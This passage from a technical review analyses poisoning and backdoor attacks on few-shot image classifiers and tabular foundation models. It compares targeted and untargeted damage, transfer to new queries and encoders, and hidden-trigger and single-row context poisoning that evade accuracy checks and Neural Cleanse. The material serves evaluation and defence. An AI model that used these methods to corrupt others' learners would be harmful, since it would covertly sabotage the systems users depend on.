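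Part of the difference between 32 and 11 points arises because the untargeted attacker has more photographs to choose from. It may pick any five of the 25, including all five from one class, while the direct attacker must use the five from the target class. An ideal untargeted search could copy any direct attack, so it would cause at least as much mean loss. If a one-class attack lowered mean accuracy by more than an untargeted attack with the same budget, the most likely explanations would be a poor untargeted search or a mismatch between loss and accuracy.

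The size of the untargeted drop is more informative. Destroying only one class in a five-way episode can lower accuracy by at most 20 points, so a 32-point drop means that the damage reached at least two classes. With an average recall of 64.8%, the drop is equivalent to losing about two and a half of the five classes. It would help to know which photographs the greedy search picked. If all five came from one class, the damage must have spread through the shared weights, but if one came from each class, the drop could also be the result of five separate local failures.

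An evaluator repeating the comparison could fill the gaps with little extra work. Both attacks should use the same episodes, ε, number of search rounds and scoring photographs, and the evaluator should save the full table of true and predicted labels after each. The one-class attack should target each of the five classes in turn, because some classes are easier to attack than others and a single randomly chosen target would add noise. The evaluator could also run a version in which the one-class attacker may alter any five photographs. Both attackers would then have the same budget, so comparing this version with the untargeted attack would isolate the effect of the goal.

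These results all come from small networks trained on small datasets, and they assume an attacker who knows the weights, the support set and the adaptation process. They are weak evidence of how large the drop would be on a current system with a large frozen encoder. The reasoning about direct and influence attacks probably carries over better. A classifier that averages frozen DINOv2 features for each class is still a prototype classifier, so altered dog images can affect how cats are classified only by moving the dog prototype. A linear probe fits the weights of all classes together, so altered dog images can also change the cat weights, but unlike MAML, it can't change the features of a cat query.

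### Later comparisons

Most later studies of few-shot image classifiers examine only one goal. Oldewage and colleagues also trace the loss back through adaptation, but their attack is untargeted. They found that it needed a high proportion of altered photographs to be effective, whereas Xu and colleagues measured a 15-point drop from altering one photograph in 25. The two studies used different learners and datasets, and some of Oldewage and colleagues' support sets have up to 500 images, so the same percentage can mean very different numbers of photographs. Tan and colleagues study only the one-class goal, with a direct attack.

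Kato, Takahashi and Suzuki (2023), in *Backdoor poisoning attacks against few-shot classifiers based on meta-learning*, demonstrated a trigger attack on MAML. They describe the work of Xu et al. and Oldewage et al. as attacks on availability, but that label doesn't cover Xu et al.'s one-class experiments.

The trigger study *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?* compares altering only the attacker's target class, only the other classes, or all of them. Altering all classes gave the highest attack success rate, and altering only the other classes preserved clean accuracy best. This resembles the contrast between direct and influence attacks, but the target class here is the supplanter (the class the attacker wants predicted), not the victim.

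The closest later comparison of broad and targeted damage at matching budgets uses tabular data instead of images. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) attacked TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, two pretrained networks that label new table rows by reading labelled example rows, without retraining. The task was to separate malicious from benign network traffic, with 2,000 example rows. For broad damage, the attacker relabelled malicious rows as benign. For targeted control, the attacker added a trigger pattern to some rows, labelled them benign, and later added the same pattern to malicious queries.

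On one of the two datasets, CIC-IDS2017, the results with the largest and smallest poisoning fractions were:

| Attack and poisoning fraction | Measure | TabPFN-2.5 | TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling, 20% | Accuracy on clean queries | 98.9% | 88.2% |
| Trigger, 20% | Accuracy on clean queries | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Trigger, 20% | Triggered malicious queries labelled benign | 100% | 100% |
| Trigger, 0.5% | Triggered malicious queries labelled benign | 95.9% | 99.7% |

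Ten triggered rows in 2,000 were enough to make the learner accept nearly every triggered malicious query as benign. Someone who measured only accuracy on clean queries would miss this and conclude that relabelling was the only harmful attack.

However, the two attackers do not have equal powers. The relabelling attacker can only change labels, while the trigger attacker can alter both the example rows and the queries. One version of the trigger sets features to ten standard deviations, far outside their normal range. The budgets may differ too, because Nassiri and colleagues describe relabelling a fraction of the malicious rows, which make up half of the examples. A 20% budget would then mean 200 relabelled rows but 400 triggered ones.

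The relabelling attack is also less general than its purpose suggests, because it changes labels in only one direction. TabICL's 88.2% accuracy means a recall of about 76% on malicious traffic if the test rows are balanced and all its mistakes are malicious rows labelled benign. In a two-class task, damage that is meant to be broad can fall almost entirely on one class, and mean accuracy then drops by only half as much as that class's recall.

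Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, targeted a single query instead. On newer versions of the same two models, the attacker replaced one example row with an exact copy of the target query, but with the wrong label. Across 30 datasets with 432 to 2,400 example rows, this changed 53% of TabICL's previously correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's. Three copies changed almost all of them. Copies with the right label changed almost none, so the wrong label caused the changes, not the duplication. The attack barely affected performance on other queries.

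## Checking whether the damage carries over to new queries, tasks and models

Alparslan's attacker copied one known query into the example rows, so the attack did not have to work on any other query. But an attacker who wants to ruin a class or a whole episode has to cause errors on photographs that users have not yet submitted. Measuring accuracy only on the queries used to build the attack will usually overstate this damage.

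An attack may also have to work when the user combines the altered photographs with different classes, runs a different model from the attacker's, or later teaches the same model more classes.

### Why the attacker's own queries overstate the damage

Suppose there are 1,000 ways to alter the support set, and each makes a different half of all possible cat queries fail. The attacker tries all of them on 15 cat photographs and keeps the one that causes the most errors. By luck alone, it will make about 13 of the 15 fail. On 15 new photographs, the same altered support set will make about seven or eight fail.

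In general, let $\ell(S',Q)$ be the average loss on query set $Q$ when the learner adapts to the altered support set $S'$, and let $\hat S(Q)$ be the altered set that does the most harm on $Q$. For a new query set $Q'$ from the same classes,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\max_{S'}\ell(S',Q)\Big]\;\ge\;\max_{S'}\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(S',Q)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{Q,Q'}\big[\ell(\hat S(Q),Q')\big]$$

The left side is the loss on the attacker's own queries, and the right side is the loss on new ones. The middle is the most harm any permitted support set could do to future queries on average. So if the search finds the best $S'$ for $Q$, the loss on the attacker's own queries overestimates the worst case and the loss on new queries underestimates it. If the search is weak, the loss can fall below the worst case even on the attacker's own queries. The gap between the two sides narrows as the attacker uses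 more queries.

Xu and colleagues' attacker scored its changes on the clean support photographs, so the search did not use the queries on which they measured the damage. Agarwal and colleagues used the test queries in their search, so the accuracies of about 10% they found may partly reflect a fit to those queries.

### Untargeted damage on unseen queries

Oldewage and colleagues measured this gap directly for an untargeted attack they call adversarial support poisoning. The attacker holds a set of labelled "seed" queries and alters the support photographs jointly so that the learner, after adapting to them, does as badly as possible on the seed queries. The researchers then tested the same altered support set on up to 50 further query sets, none of which shared a photograph with the seed set.

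The main learner was Simple CNAPS, which classifies by the nearest prototype and, like CNAPs, rescales and shifts the encoder's activations for each task. The tasks came from Meta-Dataset, a collection of image datasets in which the number of classes and examples varies from task to task. The attacker altered 20% of the examples in every class, or about 100 photographs in the largest support sets, with an ε of 0.05 and 100 search rounds.

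They compared this joint attack with the swap attack, which needs less computation because the attacker never has to trace the loss back through the adaptation. The attacker alters query photographs so that a classifier adapted on clean data mislabels them, then puts them into the support set under their true labels. In the invented episode, a cat photograph that the classifier takes for a fox would enter the support set as a "cat" and pull the cat prototype towards the foxes.

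The table shows accuracy over 500 tasks per dataset. The last column gives the drop on unseen queries as a share of the drop on seed queries.

| Dataset | Clean | Joint attack, seed queries | Joint attack, unseen queries | Swap attack, unseen queries | Share of drop that carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 78.5% | 0.0% | 7.2% | 65.3% | 91% |
| Birds | 71.4% | 1.8% | 8.9% | 50.6% | 90% |
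| CIFAR-100 | 53.5% | 2.4% | 7.7% | 25.0% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.6% | 1.6% | 13.5% | 51.8% | 81% |
| COCO (everyday objects) | 44.1% | 2.9% | 10.8% | 29.2% | 81% |
| Quick Draw (sketches) | 74.1% | 32.8% | 41.3% | 57.7% | 79% |
| Flowers | 89.1% | 10.6% | 27.7% | 78.7% | 78% |
| ImageNet | 52.2% | 1.5% | 14.8% | 42.8% | 74% |
| Traffic signs | 35.2% | 4.1% | 12.3% | 24.8% | 74% |
| Handwritten digits | 90.3% | 58.8% | 68.9% | 85.8% | 68% |

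On average, about four fifths of the drop in accuracy carried over to unseen queries. Measuring only on seed queries overstated the damage by 5 to 17 percentage points. The gap was largest on flowers, where accuracy was 10.6% on seed queries and 27.7% on unseen ones.

The joint attack lowered accuracy on unseen queries by an average of 44 points, compared with 14 for the swap attack. The drop it caused ranged from 1.6 times the swap attack's on CIFAR-100 to more than five times on aircraft. Searching through the adaptation clearly helps when the attacker knows the model.

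Oldewage and colleagues left Omniglot, textures and fungi out of the main comparison because the test sets held too few images for a fair test on new queries. On all three datasets, the attack had reduced accuracy on the seed queries to about zero. These would have been among the most impressive results in the paper, but nobody could have told how much of the damage came from fitting the attack to the seed queries.

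### The same attack on a different model

All of those results assume that the attacker prepares the photographs on the user's own model. To test a less informed attacker, Oldewage and colleagues prepared attacks on one Simple CNAPS model and applied them to two others. Both lacked the task-specific rescaling and shifting. One kept the same encoder, a ResNet18 network, and the other used a second ResNet18 trained on the same data under similar conditions. These are small changes compared with moving from MAML to a linear probe on CLIP.

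The CIFAR-100 experiments used three settings. In scenario A, the attacker altered the whole support set with an ε of 1.0, which made the changes clearly visible. Scenario B lowered ε to 0.3, and scenario C also halved the number of altered images. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under the joint attack and the swap attack.

| Scenario | Attacker's own model | Same encoder, no rescaling | Different encoder |
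|---|---|---|---|
| A: ε = 1.0, all images altered | 52.4% → 3.6% joint, 2.9% swap | 48.7% → 4.7% joint, 3.9% swap | 38.6% → 4.9% joint, 4.6% swap |
| B: ε = 0.3, all images altered | 54.2% → 3.2% joint, 4.9% swap | 50.2% → 4.6% joint, 4.0% swap | 39.1% → 10.2% joint, 9.0% swap |
| C: ε = 0.3, half altered | 54.5% → 3.6% joint, 6.6% swap | 50.5% → 32.7% joint, 28.2% swap | 40.1% → 28.9% joint, 29.9% swap |

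The difference between scenarios B and C is the most useful result. Halving the number of altered images made almost no difference on the attacker's own model, where accuracy under the joint attack stayed below 4%, but on the different encoder it cut the drop in accuracy from 29 points to 11. Switching off the rescaling in the attacker's own encoder had a similar effect, cutting the drop from 46 points to 18. A test on the attacker's own model would not have revealed this weakness in the attack.

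*Attacking Few-Shot Classifiers with Adversarial Support Poisoning*, an earlier workshop paper by Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner, reported that inserting even a small subset of malicious examples significantly reduces accuracy. Their later paper calls a high proportion necessary when discussing attacks on other models. Both claims can be true, since altering 20% of the images was enough against a known model, while altering 50% did limited harm to an unknown one.

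The transfer tests used much larger pixel changes than the main experiment. With a smaller ε of 0.1 on ImageNet tasks, only about a tenth of the damage carried over to the different encoder. The joint attack lowered accuracy from 54.1% to 16.0% on the attacker's own model and from 45.7% to 41.8% on the different encoder.

The joint attack also lost its advantage over the swap attack. Oldewage and colleagues conclude that it transferred no better, but the swap attack left lower accuracy in nine of ten transfer results (the six above and four more on ImageNet). At an ε of 0.1, the swap attack reduced accuracy on the different encoder by 10 points, to 35.7%, while the joint attack reduced it by 3.9 points.

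In the ImageNet tests, the swap attack lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points on the model the attacker had prepared it for, but by 17.0 points on the same encoder with rescaling switched on. Oldewage and colleagues do not explain the difference. The swap attack looks for queries that the classifier gets wrong, not for harmful support images, so it is not guaranteed to work best on the model it was prepared for. An evaluator who knows the user's model should still try support sets prepared on other models, because one of them may do more damage.

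### Attempts to make the untargeted attack transfer

Oldewage and colleagues suspected two causes. The two models might place their class boundaries differently, or the search might fit details of the attacker's model and of the unaltered support images. They tested four remedies:

- **Matching the user's model.** The attacker collects the user's model's predictions on the support images and gives these labels to their own model before the search. On the different encoder in scenario C, the relative drop under the joint attack doubled from 28% to 56%. The swap attack improved by nearly as much.
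- **Starting from a query attack.** The attacker spends half the rounds making the images fool the cleanly adapted classifier and the other half on the joint search. On ImageNet, this transferred no better than the ordinary joint attack and sometimes worse.
- **Changing the clean images during the search.** The altered images should then depend less on what else is in the support set. With half of the images altered, the relative drop was 27%, about the same as without the remedy.
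- **Randomly weakening the rescaling.** This should stop the search from relying on one exact version of the encoder. The best of three variants raised the relative drop to 31%.

Only the first remedy made much difference, and it requires access to the user's model. Oldewage and colleagues say that none of the four made the joint attack significantly better than the swap attack. But with the first remedy and two variants of the last, the joint attack was ahead by 2 to 4 points, and the printed 95% intervals do not overlap. The joint attack may therefore keep a small advantage in some settings, though much smaller than its lead on a known model.

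These results give no reassurance about systems built on CLIP or DINOv2, because an attacker can prepare images directly on such a public encoder. Only the classifier on top and the rest of the support set remain unknown to the attacker. Oldewage and colleagues tested the opposite case, changing the encoder and keeping the prototype classifier. For a frozen public encoder, the natural test is to prepare the attack on a prototype classifier and apply it to a linear probe, and then to do the reverse.

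### One ruined class beside new companions

Tan and colleagues designed their one-class attack to work without knowing which other classes would appear with the target, so they resampled the other four classes in every round of the search. They then tested whether the altered photographs still lowered accuracy on the target class in new episodes.

Tan and colleagues attacked two learners that compare each query with the average features of each class. RelationNet feeds the two sets of features into a small network that scores their similarity. CAN, the cross-attention network, first identifies which parts of the query and the class examples to compare. They used 5-way 5-shot tasks from miniImageNet and from CUB, a collection of bird photographs. They chose 10 target classes from miniImageNet and 25 from CUB, and prepared 50 altered support sets for each class. In each set, they altered all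 five photographs of the target class, with an ε of 12/255 for PGD.

Success rates were very high when the five altered photographs stayed the same and everything else in the episode changed, and they were higher with PGD than with the Carlini–Wagner variant. Tan and colleagues present these results only as bar charts, and their success rate includes queries that the learner would have mislabelled anyway.

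A harder test added only the pixel changes to five new photographs of the same class. Success rates fell and varied much more between classes, although some classes remained highly vulnerable. The search had optimised the changes only for the original five photographs, so a pattern that moves one cat's features far from those of other cats may have little effect on another cat.

The higher success rates apply when an attacker plants finished photographs on a website and a user downloads them, because the photographs stay the same. The lower rates are more relevant when the attacker can add a fixed pattern to a camera's pictures but does not know what the camera will photograph.

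Tan and colleagues later added prototypical networks and smaller pixel changes to their tests. When the learners kept the same altered photographs, they were about as vulnerable at an ε of 6/255 or 3/255 as at 12/255. When the changes were applied to new photographs, the weaker attacks lost more of their effect than the strongest one. Altering only one of the five photographs also reduced the success rate on CAN in both tests.

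The attack could probably be stronger. ε was 12/255, or about 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each PGD step was 0.05, so one step could move a pixel across more than half of the permitted range. Such large steps make the search coarse, and Tan and colleagues say they were not trying to find the best settings.

However, the test episodes may have reused classes and photographs from the search. Tan and colleagues drew the companions at random in both the search and the test, and they do not mention reserving any classes for testing. With 19 possible companions on miniImageNet and four in each round, each class would appear about 21 times in 100 rounds. Target-class photographs may also have been reused, because a miniImageNet class has 600 and a search that uses 15 queries per round would draw that many in 40 rounds. High success in these tests shows that the attack works with new combinations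 of classes. To show that it works with unfamiliar classes and photographs, an evaluator would have to keep some companion classes and some target-class photographs out of the search.

Some evidence suggests that changing the task weakens other attacks. Hu, Zou and colleagues studied universal perturbations, single patterns that can be added to any image, and found traditional ones ineffective in few-shot learning. They name the shift from one task to another as one of two main challenges. Tan and colleagues' search exposes the attack to that shift from the start, which may be why the attack still works when its companions change.

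The queries in such a test also have to be unaltered. Tan and colleagues held back one of the five altered photographs and had the learner classify it from the other four. A prototypical network on miniImageNet got 99.9% of these photographs right, compared with 67.9% when all five were clean, and CAN got 100%. A user who checked a support set this way would conclude that the learner recognises the class unusually well, even though it fails on ordinary photographs of that class.

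### Adding classes after the attack

In few-shot class-incremental learning, a model first learns base classes from plenty of data, then adds new classes over a series of sessions, with a few examples of each. After each session, it has to choose among all the classes learned so far. An attacker could alter the examples in one session, or alter a query and hope that it still fools the model several sessions later.

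A common version of this test on miniImageNet starts with 60 base classes and adds 40 in eight sessions of five. At the end, mean accuracy over balanced queries is

$$A = 0.6\,r_{\text{base}} + 0.4\,r_{\text{new}}$$

where $r_{\text{base}}$ and $r_{\text{new}}$ are the average recalls on base and new classes. Suppose they are 70% and 35% without an attack. An attacker who ruins every new class and leaves the base classes alone lowers mean accuracy by 14 points. An attacker who leaves the new classes alone has to lower base recall by about 23 points to get the same result. The mean does not distinguish between failing to learn new classes and forgetting old ones, so evaluators should report both recalls after every session.

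They also need a clean model that has gone through the same sessions. Accuracy tends to fall as a model adds classes, even without an attack, because it has more labels to confuse and forgets some of what it learned. Comparing the attacked model after session eight with the clean model before session one would attribute this normal decline to the attack.

*Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) offers a suitable measure for altered queries, although its learners are not few-shot. It splits each of two 100-class datasets into ten groups of ten classes, which the model learns one after another. The attacker picks a label from the first group and alters images to make the model give them that label. The paper measures the attack's success after each model update and across the whole process.

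The success rate after the last session can differ greatly from the share of images that succeed throughout. Suppose an altered image fools the first model and has a 95% chance of still fooling the model after each of the nine updates. If the chances are independent, it fools all ten versions only 63% of the time. At 80% per update, the figure is 13%. If the same images fail after every update, the two measures will be nearly equal. An evaluator should therefore follow each image through the sessions instead of comparing the average success rate after each one.

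There is less evidence on altered training examples. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) calls poisoning in continual learning largely unexplored and finds that most studies give the model the session each query belongs to. This makes the test easier, because the model only has to choose among that session's classes. It cannot, for example, assign a photograph from the third session to a class poisoned in the fifth. Without this information, the model can assign queries from any earlier session to the poisoned class. Results from the easier test may therefore understate how far the damage spreads.

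### Does broad or narrow damage carry over better?

The evidence does not allow a ranking, because no two of these studies share a model, a budget and a measure. The two main ones also tested different changes:

| | Oldewage and colleagues | Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Untargeted | One-class |
| Photographs altered | 20% of every class in the main test | All five of the target class |
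| Measure | Mean accuracy | Success rate on the target class |
| New queries | About four fifths of the drop remained | Very high success, with companions also redrawn |
| New companion classes | Not tested | Very high success |
| Same pixel changes on new photographs | Not tested | Lower and uneven success |
| Different encoder | Most of the drop lost with half the images altered | Not tested |

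The table is not enough to conclude that one-class attacks last longer. Tan and colleagues never changed the encoder, and the untargeted attack lost most of its effect when the encoder changed. They also optimised their attack to work with new companions, while Oldewage and colleagues optimised theirs for one fixed task.

However, there is reason to expect one-class attacks to transfer better between encoders when each attacker may alter five of the 25 photographs. The one-class attacker can alter every example of the target class, while an untargeted attacker who spreads the changes evenly alters only one in five examples of each class. Suppose a one-dimensional prototype classifier places cats at 0 and the fox prototype at 8, and each altered cat photograph lands at −45 on the attacker's encoder. Altering one of the five cat photographs moves the cat prototype to −9, which leaves cat queries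 at 0 closer to the fox prototype. Altering all five moves the cat prototype to −45, so both attacks succeed on this encoder.

Now suppose the user's encoder responds only a third as strongly, so that altered photographs land at −15. The concentrated attack, which alters all five cat photographs, still moves the cat prototype to −15, far enough that the classifier mislabels the cats. The thinly spread attack, which alters only one, moves it to −3, and the classifier labels them correctly.

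Scenarios B and C fit this explanation, since the untargeted attack transferred well when the attacker altered every image and poorly when the attacker altered half. But then the cause would be the share of altered examples per class rather than the attack's goal. To test which one matters, an evaluator could prepare both attacks on one encoder and run them on another, first altering one photograph per attacked class and then all five. If the one-class attack keeps its advantage in target-class recall at both levels, the goal probably matters. If the two attacks do equally well at each level, the advantage came from concentrating the budget on one class.

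## Detecting attacks that leave overall accuracy almost unchanged

A user who measures accuracy on ordinary queries may miss both single-query attacks and trigger attacks. In a 75-query episode, one extra mistake lowers accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, far less than the usual variation between episodes.

### Why ordinary triggers work poorly with five images per class

In the simplest trigger attacks, the attacker adds a pattern to some training images and labels them as the class the pattern is meant to trigger. *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?* tests six established methods on 5-way 5-shot tasks from miniImageNet. The main learner is Baseline++, which fits a linear classifier to the features of a pretrained network.

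None of the six methods achieved a high success rate while preserving accuracy on ordinary queries. BadNet, which pastes a small patch onto the images, made the classifier give the attacker's label to 36.2% of patched queries and lowered accuracy on ordinary queries from 71.4% to 64.4%. WaNet, which warps the images slightly, succeeded 59.7% of the time but lowered accuracy on ordinary queries to 46.2%.

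The paper attributes these failures to the lack of examples. Adding the pattern to an image barely changes the features that the pretrained network produces. The classifier learns the classes but misses the pattern if the attacker poisons only a few images, and if the attacker poisons many, it learns the pattern but becomes less accurate at recognizing the classes.

A user can also easily spot these attacks by looking through the support set. Putting one mislabelled image in each class means mislabelling five of the 25 support images, and anyone looking through them would notice a wolf labelled "bowl". Some methods keep the correct labels but leave the same odd pattern on several images.

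### A trigger that never appears in the support set

The same paper presents an attack that avoids both problems. The attacker chooses a patch that moves any image's features as far as possible from their unpatched values, but leaves it out of the support set and adds it only to later queries. The attacker keeps every support label correct and changes each pixel of the 25 support images by at most eight brightness levels. For the class the attacker wants predicted, these changes are "attractive perturbations", which move the images' features towards those of patched images, and for the other four classes they are "repulsive perturbations", which move the features away. A penalty keeps all the features close to their original values.

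Small shifts in a classifier's prototypes can be enough to change the label of a patched input without changing the label of an ordinary one. Suppose a prototype classifier uses two features, cats are at (0, 0), dogs are at (10, 0), and the patch adds 20 to the second feature. With clean prototypes, a patched cat at (0, 20) is 20 from the cat prototype and 22.4 from the dog prototype, so the classifier still labels it "cat". The attacker then moves the dog prototype to (10, 2) and the cat prototype to (0, −2). The patched cat is now 22 from the cat prototype and 20.6 from the dog prototype, so the classifier labels it "dog". An ordinary cat at (0, 0) is 2 from the cat prototype and 10.2 from the dog prototype, so its label doesn't change.

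The patch has to move the features a long way for this to work. If it added only 10, the patched cat would be 12 from the cat prototype and 12.8 from the dog prototype, and the attack would fail. In the experiments, enlarging the patch from 6 × 6 to 26 × 26 pixels on an 84 × 84 image raised the success rate on Baseline++ from 36.6% to 99.1%. The main results use a 16 × 16 patch, which covers less than 4% of the image:

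| Learner | Accuracy on ordinary queries, clean | Accuracy on ordinary queries, attacked | Patched queries given the attacker's label, clean | Patched queries given the attacker's label, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline++ | 71.4% | 65.5% | 19.2% | 89.1% |
| MAML | 65.2% | 63.6% | 18.1% | 81.2% |
| Prototypical network | 69.9% | 61.6% | 17.3% | 60.1% |

The clean learners gave the attacker's label to 17% to 19% of patched queries. We would expect about that rate if the evaluator patched images from all five classes. Including the attacker's own class inflates the success rate. If the attacked learner classified every patched image from that class correctly, an overall success rate of 89.1% would mean 86.4% on images from the other classes, and 60.1% would mean 50.1%. Alternatively, the evaluator may have left that class out, and the patch may have made the clean learners' predictions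 roughly random. In either case, the attack would still be strong on Baseline++ and MAML.

Prototypical networks were the least vulnerable of the three. The paper suggests this is because they do not train on the support set. A prototype moves only as far as the average of its images, while a trained classifier can give a large weight to a small but consistent difference between the attracted and repelled images.

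The attack lowered accuracy on ordinary queries by 1.6 points for MAML, 8.3 for the prototypical network, and between 2.4 and 15.4 for six other learners. Most of these drops are easy to detect in a benchmark that averages over 600 episodes. But a user with one support set has no clean version to compare it with, and accuracy varies by 8 to 10 points between clean episodes. If that user sees an accuracy of 62% instead of 70%, slightly unrepresentative photographs could easily be the cause.

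Larger encoders did not make the attack harder. With two of CLIP's vision transformers as the encoder, the attack succeeded on more than 99% of patched queries, while accuracy on ordinary queries was above 95%. The paper suggests that CLIP separates classes so well that the patch can move an image far outside all of them. The paper does not report these encoders' accuracy without the attack, so it is unknown how much the attack lowered it.

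The attacker needs to know the encoder. When the researchers prepared the support set on one network and the user ran another, the average success rate was about 20%, no better than with a clean support set. Preparing the images on several networks at once raised the rate to over 40%. A private encoder is therefore much better protected than a public one such as CLIP.

Some automatic checks also missed the attack. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that would push inputs towards one label, and it flags a classifier when the anomaly score exceeds 2. The score was over 4 for BadNet but only 0.67 for the hidden trigger. The method relies on one label's pattern being unusually small compared with the others, and with five labels there are few others to compare. Changing the images' brightness, contrast, saturation or hue lowered the attack's success rate by at most about one point. The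 success rate was still above 80% after ten further rounds of training on the clean originals of the support images.

### Backdoors in the starting weights

A user who collects and checks the support photographs can still inherit a backdoor from the pretrained model. Chen, Golubchik and Paolieri (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks on Federated Meta-Learning*, studied four users who jointly train starting weights for few-shot tasks. One malicious user sends a single poisoned update, scaled up to outweigh the others. The update trains the network to misclassify images of one class as another when they contain a visual key. For example, the network labels a yacht-like boat with the key as an arctic fox.

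On Omniglot, the attack succeeded on 77% of new images with the key, and accuracy on unfamiliar classes fell by only about one percentage point, from just over 99%. On miniImageNet, it succeeded on about half of new images but lowered accuracy from about 60% to 50%, which an accuracy check would reveal. Clean support sets did not remove the backdoor. The success rate fell by less than 10 percentage points even when users adapted the weights for ten times as many steps on correctly labelled examples.

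This attack works only if the attacker's target class is in the user's episode, so a user could test for it only with the right classes and the right key. Replacing the network's final layer with a comparison against labelled examples, and partly randomising the weights before further training, cut the success rate to about 20%, which is chance level, but on miniImageNet it also reduced accuracy on unfamiliar classes to about 35%.

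### One mislabelled row among thousands

Tabular foundation models, which process their labelled examples together with the query, allow a cleaner test of single-query attacks. Their support set, called the context, contains hundreds to thousands of rows, so they resemble few-shot learners more in how they work than in how many examples they use. One row in Alparslan's experiments makes up 0.04% to 0.23% of the context, while one image makes up 4% of the support set in a 5-way 5-shot episode.

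To plant mislabelled copies of a target row, Alparslan's attacker must know that row's features and be able to overwrite entries in the context's data source. Each attack replaces one to five randomly chosen context rows. The tasks have two classes, and the success rate covers only targets that the model labelled correctly before the attack.

The table shows the average over 30 datasets:

| Mislabelled copies | TabICL predictions flipped | TabPFN predictions flipped |
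|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 65% |
| 2 | 79% | 90% |
| 3 | 94% | 97% |

Adding a copy of the target could change the prediction regardless of the copy's label, for instance by increasing the model's attention to that part of the data. Alparslan therefore repeated every attack with the same copies in the same positions, but correctly labeled. Across both models and all budgets, these control copies flipped only one correct prediction. Adding a single control copy of the target also corrected 79% of TabICL's existing mistakes and 84% of TabPFN's.

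Alparslan measured performance on the other test rows by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random row of one class above a random row of the other. AUC changed by at most 0.001 on average, and by no more than about 0.01 on any dataset. An operator who monitored only AUC would have no reason to suspect an attack.

The averages combine very different results across datasets. For both models, one mislabelled copy of the target flipped every attacked prediction on a dataset of brain recordings and none on a dataset of pulsar signals. Correctly labelled duplicates gave strong protection. Seventeen of the targets already had at least one in the context, and a single mislabelled copy flipped none of their predictions.

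Conventional classifiers can also have this vulnerability, not only models that read their examples at prediction time. Alparslan trained three of them on the same poisoned rows. One false copy flipped 98.7% of predictions for a random forest, 52% for CatBoost, which also combines decision trees, and 1.8% for logistic regression. Logistic regression fits one weight per feature to all the rows together, so a single row among hundreds has little effect. A linear probe on frozen image features works the same way, but one false example among 25 support images has much more influence, so the 1.8% is weak evidence about few-shot probes.

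A prototype classifier should resist this attack better than the two tabular models do. Suppose five cat photographs sit at 0 and five dog photographs at 10, and the attacker replaces one dog photograph with a copy of a cat query labelled "dog". For a typical cat query at 0, the dog prototype moves only to 8, and the query is still classified as "cat". The attack works only on cat queries between about 4.4 and 5, which were already close to the boundary. A few-shot evaluation could test this by adding a correctly labelled copy of the query as a control.

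### Two routes to a flipped prediction

TabICLv2 and TabPFNv2 turn examples into predictions differently. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) looked for simple rules that reproduce each model's behaviour. For TabICLv2, assigning each query to the class with the nearest average feature vector gave 85.4% accuracy, compared with 86.4% for the model itself. TabPFNv2 behaved more like a weighted vote, in which each context row's label counts in proportion to the query's attention to that row.

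Even if TabICL resembles a prototype classifier, one row in 2,000 can flip a prediction by changing the query's feature vector. TabICL computes this vector by comparing the query with the context rows, so a false copy can change it directly. Alparslan found that the false copy does not move the class average, which a single row should barely affect. Before the attack, about one of the query's 25 nearest genuine rows belonged to the wrong class. After one false copy had flipped the prediction, about 21 did. An ordinary prototypical network does not have this weakness, because its encoder does not use the support set, but CNAPs might have it.

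In TabPFN, the false copy votes for the wrong label and also makes other rows of that class count for more. For predictions that one copy flipped, the average weights were:

| Source of the vote | Before the attack | After one false copy |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine rows with the wrong label for this query | 11% | 45% |
| The false copy | – | 31% |
| Rows with the true label | 89% | 23% |

The copy alone holds well under half the vote. If the weight of the genuine rows had stayed at 11%, the wrong label would have had about 42% and lost. Three copies together held 72% of the vote, and the true label held only 4%. The model is then confident in the wrong label, so having a person review low-confidence predictions would not catch the attack.

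### Broad damage on the same kinds of model

Untargeted attacks on these models had much smaller effects. Biloš and colleagues flipped the labels of "hubs", the context rows with the smallest average distance to the others. Across 49 datasets, this lowered TabPFNv2's mean accuracy from 0.854 to 0.828. The accuracy of XGBoost, a conventional tree-based classifier, fell further, from 0.828 to 0.782. On a smaller set of 24 datasets, the same attack lowered accuracy by 3.7 points for TabPFNv2 and 3.3 points for TabICLv2.

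Biloš and colleagues also added a single mislabelled row at the centre of a class, which left TabPFNv2's mean accuracy practically unchanged at 0.855. Comparing this with Alparslan's results suggests that a false row does the most harm when it sits exactly on the query. But mean accuracy could not have shown whether the row flipped the predictions for a few nearby queries. An evaluator would have to measure accuracy on the queries nearest the added row to find out.

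An untargeted attack that replaces every value in a column with its rank can do more damage than wrong labels. It keeps the order of the values but removes the distances between them. TabPFNv2 lost 8.0 points and TabICLv2 lost 10.1, but Mitra, a third model, lost only 0.4 because it already converts values to a rank-like scale. The choice of untargeted attack can therefore change which model looks most robust.

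In the comparison by Nassiri and colleagues described earlier, relabelling 20% of the rows lowered TabICL's accuracy to 88.2% and barely affected TabPFN-2.5, while a trigger in 0.5% of rows almost always worked on both. Results were similar on their second dataset, traffic from internet-connected household devices. Relabelling left TabPFN-2.5 at 99.6% accuracy and TabICL at 86.9%, and the trigger succeeded in 100% and 99.7% of cases, respectively.

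TabICL's 88.2% is an imprecise estimate. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 7.3 points across the five runs, giving a 95% interval of about 79% to 97%. The damage also appeared suddenly. TabICL still scored 99.2% with 10% relabelled, so a test that stopped there would have found almost no weakness.

One attack left accuracy unchanged because it had no measurable effect. The attacker could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows entered the context, and favoured rows close to the other class. Even when these rows made up 20% of the context, accuracy did not fall consistently, including on the hardest test rows. The trigger attack changed accuracy just as little, but it gave the attacker almost complete control over how triggered traffic was classified.

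### Why the two goals rank so differently

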